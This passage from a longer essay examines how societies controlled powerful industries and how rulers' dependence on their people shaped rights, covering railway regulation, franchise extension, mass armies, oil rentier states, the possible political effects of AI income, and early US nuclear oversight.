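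Firms sometimes used bribery, but they also had better lawyers, could delay a case for years, and benefited from legal doctrine. In 1866 New York's highest court held that a railway that caused a fire was liable only for the nearest house. Glaeser and Shleifer treat all these advantages as "subversion" and don't think the exact mechanism matters, which is true for their model. But it matters for anyone trying to repair a court, because replacing a corrupt judge won't change a doctrine that honest judges also apply.

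### When damages cost more than a judge

Glaeser and Shleifer explain why larger firms became harder to control through lawsuits, when earlier economic theories implied they should be easier to control because they can afford to pay damages. In their model, a firm subverts the law when doing so costs less than the penalty it faces. Penalties have to grow with the firm, but the cost of corrupting or intimidating a judge may not.

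Suppose a small railway can cut its annual chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5% by buying safer brakes for $1,000 a year. The law can encourage this purchase in three ways.

- **Strict liability.** The railway pays damages after any accident. The brakes reduce its chance of paying by five percentage points, so they are worth buying only if damages are at least $20,000.
- **Negligence.** The railway pays only if it has an accident without the brakes. Buying them removes a 10% chance of paying, so damages of $10,000 are enough.
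- **Inspection.** A regulator fines the railway for lacking the brakes, whether or not there is an accident. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, a fine of $2,000 is enough.

In general, a precaution costs *K* and cuts the chance of an accident from *P*₁ to *P*₂, and inspectors notice its absence with probability *p*. These minimum penalties are then *K*/(*P*₁ − *P*₂), *K*/*P*₁ and *K*/*p*. Inspection needs the smallest penalty as long as inspectors are more likely to notice a missing precaution than an accident is to happen without it.

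Now let the railway grow while the cost of subverting a judge or an inspector stays at $40,000.

| Cost of the brakes | Damages needed under strict liability | Damages needed under negligence | Fine needed with inspection | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | All three |
| $3,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 | Negligence and inspection |
| $10,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | Inspection only |
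| $30,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 | Nothing |

The judges in the last row are no worse than those in the first. A court system that used to work can fail simply because the defendants have grown larger. Raising damages makes the problem worse, because it gives the firm more reason to subvert the court.

Inspection can waste money because the inspector can't tell which railways need the brakes and makes them all buy them. If an accident on the small railway does $50,000 of harm, the brakes prevent $2,500 of harm a year on average. If the brakes make no difference on half of all lines, the average benefit falls to $1,250, which is still more than the $1,000 they cost. But if an accident does only $30,000 of harm, the average benefit is $750, and no rule would be better. Strict liability avoids this waste when courts can enforce it, since a railway that gains nothing from the brakes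 won't buy them.

When a firm can defeat both courts and regulators, Glaeser and Shleifer recommend doing nothing, because a rule would add bribery to the original harm. Their example is a commission that Russia set up in 1992 to control monopolies. It couldn't stand up to large enterprises, so it listed small firms such as bakeries as possible monopolies, and their owners often paid bribes to get off the list.

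The advantage of inspection over negligence also depends on when the firm pays for subversion. For simplicity, Glaeser and Shleifer say that it pays before any accident, but their results fit a firm that waits until it faces a penalty. Under either rule, a firm that had to pay in advance would compare the $40,000 with the price of the brakes, so inspection would lose its advantage. The results fit bribing a juror after an accident, but they fit less well with helping a political machine choose judges, which industrialists also did.

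*The Rise of the Regulatory State* gives a second reason to prefer regulators to judges: an agency can reward its staff for finding violations, while judges are usually shielded from such incentives. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* rejects any general preference for regulators, because private parties can subvert them too. In the model, regulators also fail once a firm is large enough, which supports part of this objection.

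### A commission that could reject rates but not set them

The states were the first to try to regulate railways, beginning with a commission in Massachusetts. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate rates for journeys that were even partly interstate. Congress had not passed a law on these rates, so nobody could regulate them. It passed a compromise in 1887, after considering more than 150 bills over nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act*.

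The Interstate Commerce Act created a commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* summarises the law as requiring "reasonable and just" rates and banning rebates. The Act also banned pooling, in which competing railways divided traffic or revenue among themselves. The commission could investigate complaints and reject an unjust rate. But the Act didn't expressly let it choose a new one, so a railway whose $1 rate was rejected could try 95 cents.

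For ten years the commission assumed that it could set rates anyway. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had given it no power to set rates, "either maximum or minimum or absolute" (text on Justia). The Court also ruled that the commission couldn't decide what rate would have been reasonable in the past and then ask a court to impose it for the future.

Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that the Court's decisions had left the commission without authority "to do anything of an effective character". According to Gordon, the commission won only one appeal in the Supreme Court between 1897 and 1906, in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*.

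Glaeser and Shleifer expect an organised regulator to do better in court than an injured individual would, and the commission's record fits poorly with that expectation. But Congress had left the power out of the statute, which was a compromise, and a court could conclude as much by reading it strictly. The railways could benefit from that gap without subverting anyone, so the commission's record isn't evidence that they had corrupted the justices.

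Congress closed the gap slowly. Later laws helped the commission stop rebates, and the Hepburn Act of 1906 finally let it set rates. The commission became a model for many other federal agencies, as the National Archives' *Milestone Documents* notes.

### Did the public control the railways, or the reverse?

On one reading, voters used the commission to restrain companies that the courts had failed to control. The main alternative is the theory of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. He argued that industries generally acquire regulation to increase their own profits.

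The origins of the commission support the first reading. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that the public and populist politicians pushed for regulation, while industry opposed it. Farmers and small businesses had suffered from local railway monopolies and from larger rivals that got special deals on freight. The ban on pooling is hard to explain as a gift to the railways, because pooling was a way for them to limit competition. A captured commission would also have had little reason to spend a decade fighting railways in court.

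Parts of the Act could still have helped the industry. A railway that gave rebates to keep a large customer lost revenue, but it couldn't safely stop unless its rivals stopped too. A ban on rebates would solve that problem. A commission without the power to set rates could also calm public anger at little cost to the companies. But these possible motives are weaker evidence of what the railways wanted than their opposition at the time.

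The capture theory is more convincing for later decades. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that capture became important in the twentieth century, partly because people moved between agencies and the firms they regulated. The commission eventually gained authority over road and water transport, as Annenberg Classroom's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* records. Trucks and barges compete with trains, so one agency could protect each industry from the others. This doesn't show that it did, but many economists came to believe that regulation was limiting competition. The United States began to deregulate trucking and other industries in the 1970s, and the commission closed in 1995.

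Both readings can be right, but about different periods. A public angry enough to create an agency may later lose interest in it, while the companies it regulates keep watching it closely. Glaeser and Shleifer add that as corruption of judges became less common, people had more reason to worry about captured regulators. However, they mostly accept the reformers' complaints about the courts without question, even though those reformers had a cause to promote.

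### What it took to catch up with the railways

Nearly forty years passed between the first federal bills and the Hepburn Act, and the delay did harm. By 1900 industrial accidents killed about 35,000 Americans a year. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that efficiency can't explain the timing, since regulation would have been worthwhile years or even decades earlier. They argue that the harm had to reach enough voters first. As more people worked for large companies, or depended on railways to sell what they made, more had a reason to object. National magazines could investigate industry without relying on local businesses for support.

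Stronger political parties may have helped too. Lamoreaux and Wallis argue that once legislators could no longer buy votes with special favours, only lasting parties could hold together a majority for broad laws. States then began to rebuild their administrative capacity and regulate more of the economy. If so, Pennsylvania's party bosses helped make later regulation possible, although they were trying to control their own factions.

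The railways grew powerful, but they still needed workers, customers and land, and they couldn't stop voters from electing a hostile Congress. Reformers also tried to limit the railways' influence on elections. Early twentieth-century laws barred corporations from contributing to candidates after the discovery "that business corrupts politics", as Lamoreaux and Novak put it in *Introduction*. Spending by AI companies has revived that worry. The public was able to act forty years late because it still had its vote and its economic importance. If AI reduces that economic importance, as some arguments about automation predict, waiting would be more dangerous.

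Glaeser and Shleifer's model also suggests that governments shouldn't rely on lawsuits after a disaster to control the largest AI companies. The damages might be enormous, which would give the company a strong reason to delay the case, lobby for immunity or influence the court. Smaller penalties for skipping a required precaution would be easier to enforce. An inspector can see whether a train has brakes, but inspection loses much of its advantage if nobody agrees on which precautions make an AI system safe, or if only the company can tell whether it has taken them.

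The history of charters is a reason to write requirements for AI companies as general laws. A government that negotiates separate terms with each company would return to something like the special charter. Each company would have a deal to protect, and officials would have favours to withhold from its competitors.

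## Mass armies and oil: when rulers need their people more, and less

Many arguments about AI assume that people gain rights when rulers need them and lose influence when rulers don't. Two changes since the mid-nineteenth century help to test this assumption. Railways let governments field armies of millions, so they needed ordinary men more. Oil had the opposite effect, since a government with oil to sell can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing anyone's wages.

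### Why an elite would share the vote

Poorer voters tend to want higher taxes on the rich, so it is puzzling that the rich ever gave them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that this solved a commitment problem. An elite facing a revolt can offer money, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger passes. With the vote, the poor can set taxes themselves even after they can no longer threaten a revolt.

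Suppose a country has 80 poor people who earn 50 a year each and 20 rich people who earn 300 each. No government can tax more than 40% of income, because above that rate people would hide their work. In a democracy, the poor would control taxation, set the rate at 40% and share the revenue equally among everyone, leaving each poor person with 70. A revolution would give the poor the whole economy but permanently destroy 52% of it, so each poor person would get 60 and the rich would get nothing. The poor therefore prefer democracy to revolution, and revolution to what they have now.

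In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, and the rich pay them nothing. Suppose everyone values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's, and the rich keep power but pay the poor the maximum whenever there is unrest. The value of this arrangement to the poor depends on how often unrest occurs.

| Chance of unrest in any year | Steady yearly income that the poor would value equally | Is it enough to prevent a revolution worth 60 a year? |
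|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8 | No |
| 20% | 55.6 | No |
| 44% | About 60 | Just about |
| 60% | 62.8 | Yes |
| 80% | 66.4 | Yes |

If unrest comes in fewer than 44% of years, money alone won't prevent a revolution, and the rich have to extend the vote. Above that threshold, they can keep power by paying. Oddly, the model implies that well-organised workers who often threaten revolt may be less likely to win the vote than disorganised ones who seldom get the chance, because a frequent threat makes the promise of future payments believable. Inequality raises the threshold, which would be 81% if each poor person earned 40 instead of 50 and total income stayed the same.

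Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later published a correction to the paper. The difficulty is visible in the table, which assumes that poor people who accept money this time will get only money next time. If they expect to get the vote at the next outbreak, waiting becomes more attractive. With a 20% chance of unrest, taking this year's payment and waiting for the vote is worth 649 today, while revolution is worth 600, so the rich could put reform off. But if they always put it off, the poor would stop expecting it and revolt. On these numbers, the rich are sure to extend the vote at once only if the chance of unrest is below about 7%. Between 7% and 44%, they sometimes extend the vote and sometimes offer only money, which sometimes leads to revolution.

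The main historical evidence comes from Britain. Parliament widened the vote in 1832 after two decades of riots, and again in 1867, a year after riots in Hyde Park. The second reform raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and gave working-class men a majority in every urban constituency. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, as saying its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne 2024) argues that they misread Grey and made errors in presenting the evidence. This criticism weakens the case for 1832 more than the case for 1867.

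Acemoglu and Robinson's example of the odd implication is Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe and introduced a welfare state, while Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote. Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, objects that Germany did give most men the vote, at unification, and that its social insurance redistributed very little. Acemoglu and Robinson discount that vote because landlords controlled it in the countryside and the parliament couldn't appoint ministers. Their description of imperial Germany is fair, but it makes the example too ambiguous to support the theory.

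### Railways and armies of millions

Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured how much railways changed this. They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and compared each country with itself over time, using 443 observations, each for one country in one year of war.

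Wartime armies averaged about 480,000 men in the nineteenth century and 2.8 million in the twentieth. The share of the population under arms doubled from 1.7% to 3.4%. Onorato and colleagues found no significant change in army size after 1789, although historians often credit the French Revolution with inventing the citizen army. After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, armies were about 2 million men larger on average. After 1970, as precise long-range missiles became available, they were about 1.2 million men smaller.

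These dates are weak evidence by themselves, since the period after 1859 includes both world wars and most of industrialisation. The length of each country's railway track is better evidence. Each extra 1,000 kilometres was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more soldiers, depending on what else the estimate took into account. Earlier research suggests that this is not because governments that wanted big armies built more track. States that faced military threats tended to take over their railways, and states that did so then built less new track than those that left them in private hands. There is no similar evidence against reverse causation in the estimates for missiles.

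Governments couldn't fill armies of this size with volunteers and the poor alone. Austria made conscription universal in 1868, Japan in 1873, Russia in 1874 and Italy in 1907. France let richer men buy substitutes until 1872 and kept some exemptions until 1905.

John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2017) that ordinary people gained political rights mainly when rulers needed large numbers of them to fight. Rulers who could hire soldiers had to bargain only with the people who supplied the money. On this view, the world wars helped spread democracy because they required almost everyone's cooperation, and property owners who feared defeat had reason to accept wider political rights in return.

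The First World War fits this account well. Boix (2023) reports in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* that about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections and votes for all men in 1914, rising to 42% just after the war. The nineteenth century fits it badly. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 while it had a volunteer army, and it had no conscription until 1916. Prussia adopted universal military service in 1813, at least in principle, but later used a voting system that gave the rich far more weight. Russia had universal conscription for three decades before it held a national election.

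Rulers could also reward military service in other ways. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that governments made people willing to fight by providing public goods, taking less for themselves and teaching people to see themselves as one nation. A peasant could get a village school this way and still have no power to remove the ruler.

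### Conquered, granted or lost by mistake

Przeworski tested these explanations on a dataset of suffrage rules covering the whole world since representative institutions began. Extensions to poorer classes tended to follow signs of unrest, which supports Acemoglu and Robinson. Neither the size of the army nor its growth over the following year made a difference. Przeworski checked the growth because one theory holds that rulers grant the vote before they mobilise. War did seem to matter for the voting age, which countries were much more likely to lower in the years after a war.

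Unrest can cause reform, but reform can also cause unrest, since a government that is already discussing it may encourage people to demonstrate. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tried to separate the two effects by looking at revolutions in neighbouring countries, which frighten a government that did not cause them. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, they found robust evidence consistent with the threat of revolution triggering reform, and some evidence that war triggered it.

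Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, in *Martial Origins of Democracy*, found that conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. They found no link between conscription and other parts of democracy. This can be consistent with Przeworski's result, because an army's size doesn't show whether its soldiers are conscripts or whether they are fighting. A ruler may owe much more to a conscript who fights than to one who spends two years in a barracks.

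Neither explanation works well for women's suffrage. Acemoglu and Robinson say that changing social values probably mattered more than redistribution. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that women won the vote gradually, after some men already had it, in 44% of the countries that gave it to them. In these cases, reform depended on politicians who faced real competition and believed that women would support their party. Przeworski also found electoral motives behind women's suffrage. People can therefore gain rights because politicians need votes, even when nobody needs more soldiers or fears a revolution. This influence could survive automation as long as elections decide who governs.

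The political scientist Daniel Treisman doubts that rulers usually chose democracy. He studied every democratisation since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice, whether to prevent revolution, motivate soldiers or outbid rivals, might help to explain about a third of the cases. In more than two-thirds, he found evidence that rulers had weakened their hold on power by mistake while trying to prevent democracy.

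This is a serious problem for a theory in which rulers trade rights for service, but the public's leverage still matters. A ruler's mistake brings democracy only if other people can take advantage of it, and striking workers or disobedient conscripts are well placed to do so. AI could also affect how often rulers make mistakes. If AI surveillance helped dictators notice opposition earlier, they might make fewer of the mistakes that used to remove them from power, but they might also trust a faulty system and make new ones.

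### Skills and wages as a rival explanation

Boix explains the timing of full democracy by the kind of worker industry needed. Early factories replaced artisans with low-paid, unskilled labourers. Labour's share of British national income fell from around 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845, and the rich would not accept votes for everyone in such an unequal country. Electric motors and assembly lines later required workers who could read instructions and repair machines. Average earnings in American commerce and industry rose by 69% between 1913 and 1937 and more than tripled by 1975. As incomes became more equal, the rich had less to fear from poorer voters.

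Boix disagrees with Acemoglu and Robinson about inequality. In Acemoglu and Robinson's franchise model, inequality makes it harder for rulers to keep control without extending the vote, while Boix argues that rulers extend it more easily when the country is more equal. Britain's 1867 reform should help decide between them, but estimates of British inequality at the time conflict. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates in which it was still rising and peaked around 1871. Boix cites others in which the richest fifth's share of income fell from 63% in 1801 to 58% in 1867.

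The two accounts may explain different stages. Fear of unrest could lead an elite to give some working men the vote, and rising wages could make it easier for the elite to accept the result. Boix's account also depends partly on need, since employers raised wages to get skilled workers. If Boix is right, AI could weaken support for democracy among the rich by widening the income gap, even if governments still needed soldiers.

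### What oil money did to governments

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, usually on oil or minerals, rather than taxes on its people. Political scientists have long suspected that such states are less democratic. Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score with its oil exports as a share of the economy five years earlier, controlling for income and several other differences. Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East.

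Ross suggested several reasons. A government with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people push less for representation. It can also pay for a large security force. And oil makes a country richer without moving many people into the educated, specialised jobs that help them organise. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were about 50% more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers.

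Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing different countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might have made it an autocracy anyway. They therefore tracked countries over time, some from as early as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared producers with resource-poor countries in the same region. They found no such decline in democracy, and many of their estimates pointed to a slight increase.

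Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this method assumes oil had the same effect throughout the period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies controlled most of the world's oil trade and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross let the effect change over time in Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found that from about 1980 oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, an effect hidden by the average over two centuries.

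Nationalisation changed who received the money, which is a good reason for choosing this date, even though researchers can usually find some date that makes a result appear. The date also limits what the evidence can show. The decades after 1980 were unusually good for democracy, and many dictatorships without oil fell, while oil-rich rulers mostly stayed in power. Andersen and Ross therefore show that oil can prevent people from gaining rights, not that it takes away rights they already have.

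Oil money doesn't determine how a dictator treats people, either. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil income when they face a credible threat of revolt. Omanis gained schools and hospitals this way, but not the power to choose their government.

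### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway had been a stable democracy since it became independent in 1905, more than sixty years before it found large amounts of oil. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised its finance ministry, points out that it already had honest officials, working courts and a press that scrutinized the government. When the oil money came in, opposition parties, journalists and judges could see how ministers spent it and object. Norway put much of the money into a public fund now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen.

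Norway also never became as dependent on oil as many dictatorships did. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norwegian governments still needed people to work and pay taxes, so Norway is weaker evidence than it first seems that good institutions can survive without the public's economic leverage. It does show that these institutions can survive very large oil rents.

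### Is AI income like oil income?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could do to most countries what oil did to rentier states. If AI did the work, investing in people would bring governments little tax revenue, and companies would have little reason to pay them well. Drago and Laine think this curse would be stronger than oil's, because AI keeps improving, never runs out, and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. They expect the two ways out of the oil curse, strong institutions and a varied economy, to be harder to achieve with AI. They also doubt that people could win concessions by threatening revolt, as Omanis did, once a government had advanced surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

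Drago and Laine's most useful suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If taxes on AI companies raised that share to about what Norway or Saudi Arabia gets from oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula to show how revenue from taxes on work could shrink. The maximum a government can raise from these taxes, as a share of the economy, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% when capital receives 40% of income, 16.7% when it receives 80%, and 4.8% when it receives 95%. Irwin and colleagues propose replacing some of the lost revenue with a "token tax", a surcharge on each use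 of an AI model. They also repeat the comparison with rentier states, but overstate it when they write that most people in Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Oman live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

The first problem with comparing AI to oil is who receives the money. Andersen and Ross's evidence suggests that oil did its political damage after governments took the profits from private companies. AI profits now go to private companies, and Irwin and colleagues warn that multinational firms can move them to low-tax countries. A government in that position loses displaced workers' taxes without gaining revenue like that from oil. It would come to resemble an oil state only if it taxed or owned AI on a very large scale, but the taxes proposed to support displaced workers would have that effect. Norway's experience suggests that such taxes are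 safest if a legislature controls the money from the start, while the government still needs other taxpayers.

Oil states also sell mainly to foreigners, so poverty at home doesn't hurt sales. AI companies sell to businesses whose customers mostly live on wages, so mass poverty would reduce the AI companies' income. Drago and Laine reply that firms, governments and the very rich could eventually trade mainly with one another. That is possible, but it requires much more automation than their argument about tax revenue does.

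In another way, the comparison understates how much AI could weaken people's position. Oil doesn't replace farmers or shopkeepers, so people whom an oil-rich ruler neglects can still earn a living and may one day have something the ruler wants. AI that replaced their labour would take away that possibility too.

The effect on the owners of AI is harder to predict. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) argues that rich people accept democracy more readily when they can move their wealth out of a government's reach. Owners of oil can't move an oilfield. Owners of AI can quickly copy a model to another country, but not a data centre or a power station. They might therefore fear democratic taxation less than owners of oil do, but being able to move models would also make it harder for voters to get a share of the gains.

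### Armies without conscripts

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) combines the arguments about soldiers and workers in a review of existing research on why democracies arose and lasted. The paper identifies two main routes by which AI could end them. On the familiar economic route, elites who no longer need educated workers have less reason to tolerate democracy. On the military route, governments no longer have to reward citizens for fighting, and new weapons and surveillance make revolts easier to prevent. Von Knebel adds that AI could remove an old weakness of dictatorships by helping a central government process far more information than Soviet planners could.

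The military route depends on a doubtful reading of history. Von Knebel thinks it unlikely that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, partly because countries where many people own guns aren't noticeably more democratic. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of the danger Acemoglu and Robinson describe, which comes from people acting together. Von Knebel gives more weight to rulers' need for large armies, but this factor made no difference in Przeworski's tests. Ingesson and colleagues found some support for the role of armies, but only in wartime and for men's suffrage.

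Events since 1970 also count against a simple version of the argument, because democracy spread most widely in the same decades that mass armies were shrinking. Great powers now mobilise a much smaller share of their populations for war than they did in the world wars. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote from the people it no longer drafted. By Boix's count, democracies made up 30% to 40% of independent countries in the middle of the twentieth century and about 60% by the early 2000s.

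This doesn't settle what automated armies would do, because the smaller forces of the late twentieth century still consisted of people who could refuse to shoot at a crowd, and governments still needed everyone else's work and taxes. Von Knebel also notes that autonomous weapons may become available to groups outside the state within two decades, which could give rulers a new reason to keep people content but make everyone much less safe.

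### Losing rights and failing to gain them

Established democracies can collapse. By Boix's count, 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men just after the First World War, and only 13 did in 1940. Governments in those years needed factory workers and conscripts as much as any in history. Germany's rulers needed millions of both after 1933 and got them without free elections, using propaganda, jobs and terror. So a ruler's need for people doesn't guarantee their rights, because the ruler may find another way to make them cooperate.

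There is much less evidence that democracies collapse because rulers need people less. Przeworski's study left out cases where countries took the vote away, so it can't test this claim. The oil evidence is mixed. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Von Knebel cites a finding that democracies dependent on oil are more likely to slide into authoritarian rule. These findings could both be true if the democracies that slid were weak to begin with.

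Von Knebel reports a study by Boese and colleagues in which economic development made democracies less likely to start declining but did not protect them once they had. Only about a fifth of the democracies that started to decline avoided a breakdown. For rich democracies, the ability to respond to AI's effects before any decline begins may therefore matter most.

Boix is fairly hopeful about that. As long as elections are competitive, politicians have a reason to help people who lose work or income, and AI should make rich countries richer and so more able to pay for that help. The same electoral motive helped women win the vote. It works only while governments can tax the gains from AI and losing parties still leave office.

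Poorer countries have less protection. Many hoped to grow rich by exporting cheap goods, as several Asian countries did. Boix expects that if robots do the work, companies will move factories back to rich countries, near their customers. Poorer countries could then lose, or never get, the industrial jobs and rising wages that made democracy easier to establish elsewhere. Their governments could still buy surveillance systems from abroad.

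## Nuclear energy in the United States, 1946 to 1977

Congress was much better placed to oversee nuclear energy than governments had been with printing presses and railways, which had spread widely before governments worked out how to do this. The first Senate bill on nuclear energy came a month after an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. At that time, the government ran the whole atomic programme and no company had a nuclear business to defend. Congress soon created a civilian agency to run the technology and a powerful committee to watch the agency. But both also set out to promote nuclear energy, and they kept much of what they knew about it secret.

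### The fight over who would control the atom

The War Department had started planning for peacetime control of atomic energy in 1944 and hoped to get a bill through Congress quickly. Its May-Johnson bill, introduced in October 1945, would have put atomic energy under a commission that the military could expect to dominate. The president would have had great difficulty removing the people who ran it. President Harry Truman endorsed the bill, and the House Military Affairs Committee approved it within weeks.

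*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes how atomic scientists and others protested and demanded longer public hearings. Several senators feared that sending the bill to their own military committee would suggest that atomic energy was only for war. The Senate instead set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator. Truman then privately withdrew his support because the White House had noticed how far the bill would limit his authority.

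McMahon's rival bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 after months of compromise. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilian commissioners whom the president could remove. The armed forces got a liaison committee with its own route to the president, and Congress got a joint committee to oversee the agency. The government kept a monopoly on fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb) and on the plants that made it. The Act also created a category of secret information called "restricted data".

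Some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had opposed big government throughout their careers, championed this state monopoly. Clare Boothe Luce, a Republican representative, said that many members were torn between distaste for the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security. The House passed the bill 256 to 79. This elite bargain was probably easier to reach because no private owner had to give anything up.

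### A committee with its own secrets

During the war, the government had hidden the cost of the atomic bomb in several agencies' budgets, and four congressional chairmen had approved the money on behalf of the rest of Congress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, may have followed this example. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which considers the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence agencies, explains why it was so powerful.

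The 1946 Act required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee insisted on hearing about decisions before the agency had made them. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee. Normally the House and Senate consider a bill in separate committees, and members of both houses then negotiate the differences. The Joint Committee wrote one bill for both houses, and if they still disagreed, its own members did the negotiating. The committee employed about 20 staff, while the limit for most committees was ten.

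The committee's powers also grew. From 1951, the AEC had to give the committee thirty days' notice before it shared restricted data with another country, so that Congress could block the exchange. (The Supreme Court struck down vetoes of this kind in 1983.) A 1954 law required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed too, and let the committee classify its own information, which helped it withhold that information from other committees.

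Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. After the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept them overseas, he joined the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1971 and found out. Members without such access had little basis for challenging atomic energy bills, and Congress almost always followed the Joint Committee when it was united. The Joint Committee and the executive settled many important questions between themselves, without public debate. In 1974, Congress finally passed a bill, sponsored by Symington, that required the Joint Committee's members to report to both houses every year (Office of Management and Budget, *Enrolled Bill S. 3802*, 1974).

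Access to nuclear information had become what North, Wallis and Weingast call a privilege, and those who had it gained from excluding others. Secrecy protected both the weapons from Soviet spies and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's position in Congress.

The committee was powerful. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953, withheld information from it and fought with it for years, then turned down a second term. His successor had to promise to run the agency the way the committee wanted before it would confirm him. But the committee's members believed strongly in nuclear power and used their influence mostly to make the AEC build more and faster.

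### Bringing in private companies

By 1954 American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to develop nuclear electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) argues that this fear mattered more than any need for electricity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence and gave them access to technical information, while the government still owned the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to make weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers.

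Few companies hurried to take part. Nuclear plants cost much more than coal plants, and participants at a 1957 management conference saw little chance of quick profits for about a decade. The AEC therefore did research for the companies in its own laboratories, subsidised some of the companies' own research, and offered to lend them fuel without charge for seven years. The industry had no rents to distribute yet, so the government was covering part of its costs.

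Democrats on the Joint Committee still found progress too slow. In 1956 two of them proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and Congress narrowly rejected the idea. If private companies didn't build reactors soon, the government might build them instead. This gave Strauss, who favoured private enterprise, a strong reason to approve the applications he had.

### The Detroit reactor and the Price-Anderson Act

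One application came from a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, which wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, an advanced type, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts concluded that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, Strauss let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction in August 1956 by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. They refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only if the committee kept it confidential.

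The committee knew about the report because Thomas Murray, the commissioner who later voted against the permit, had described it to the committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson. Anderson responded by proposing three reforms. The panel of experts would become permanent by law, the AEC would publish its reports on reactor applications, and every application would get a public hearing. The AEC disliked all three, so Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted.

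That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the industry's liability for an accident. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million for each reactor, far more than they offered any other industry but much less than a serious accident might cost. General Electric threatened to stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless Congress addressed the remaining liability. Consolidated Edison said it would not load fuel into its Indian Point plant, near New York City. Anderson rather arbitrarily chose $500 million of government cover to avoid handing the industry a "blank check".

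Congress later moved much of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current rules for large reactors.

| Damage from one accident | Who paid under the 1957 Act | Who pays under the rules in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Private insurers, up to $60 million | Private insurers, up to $500 million |
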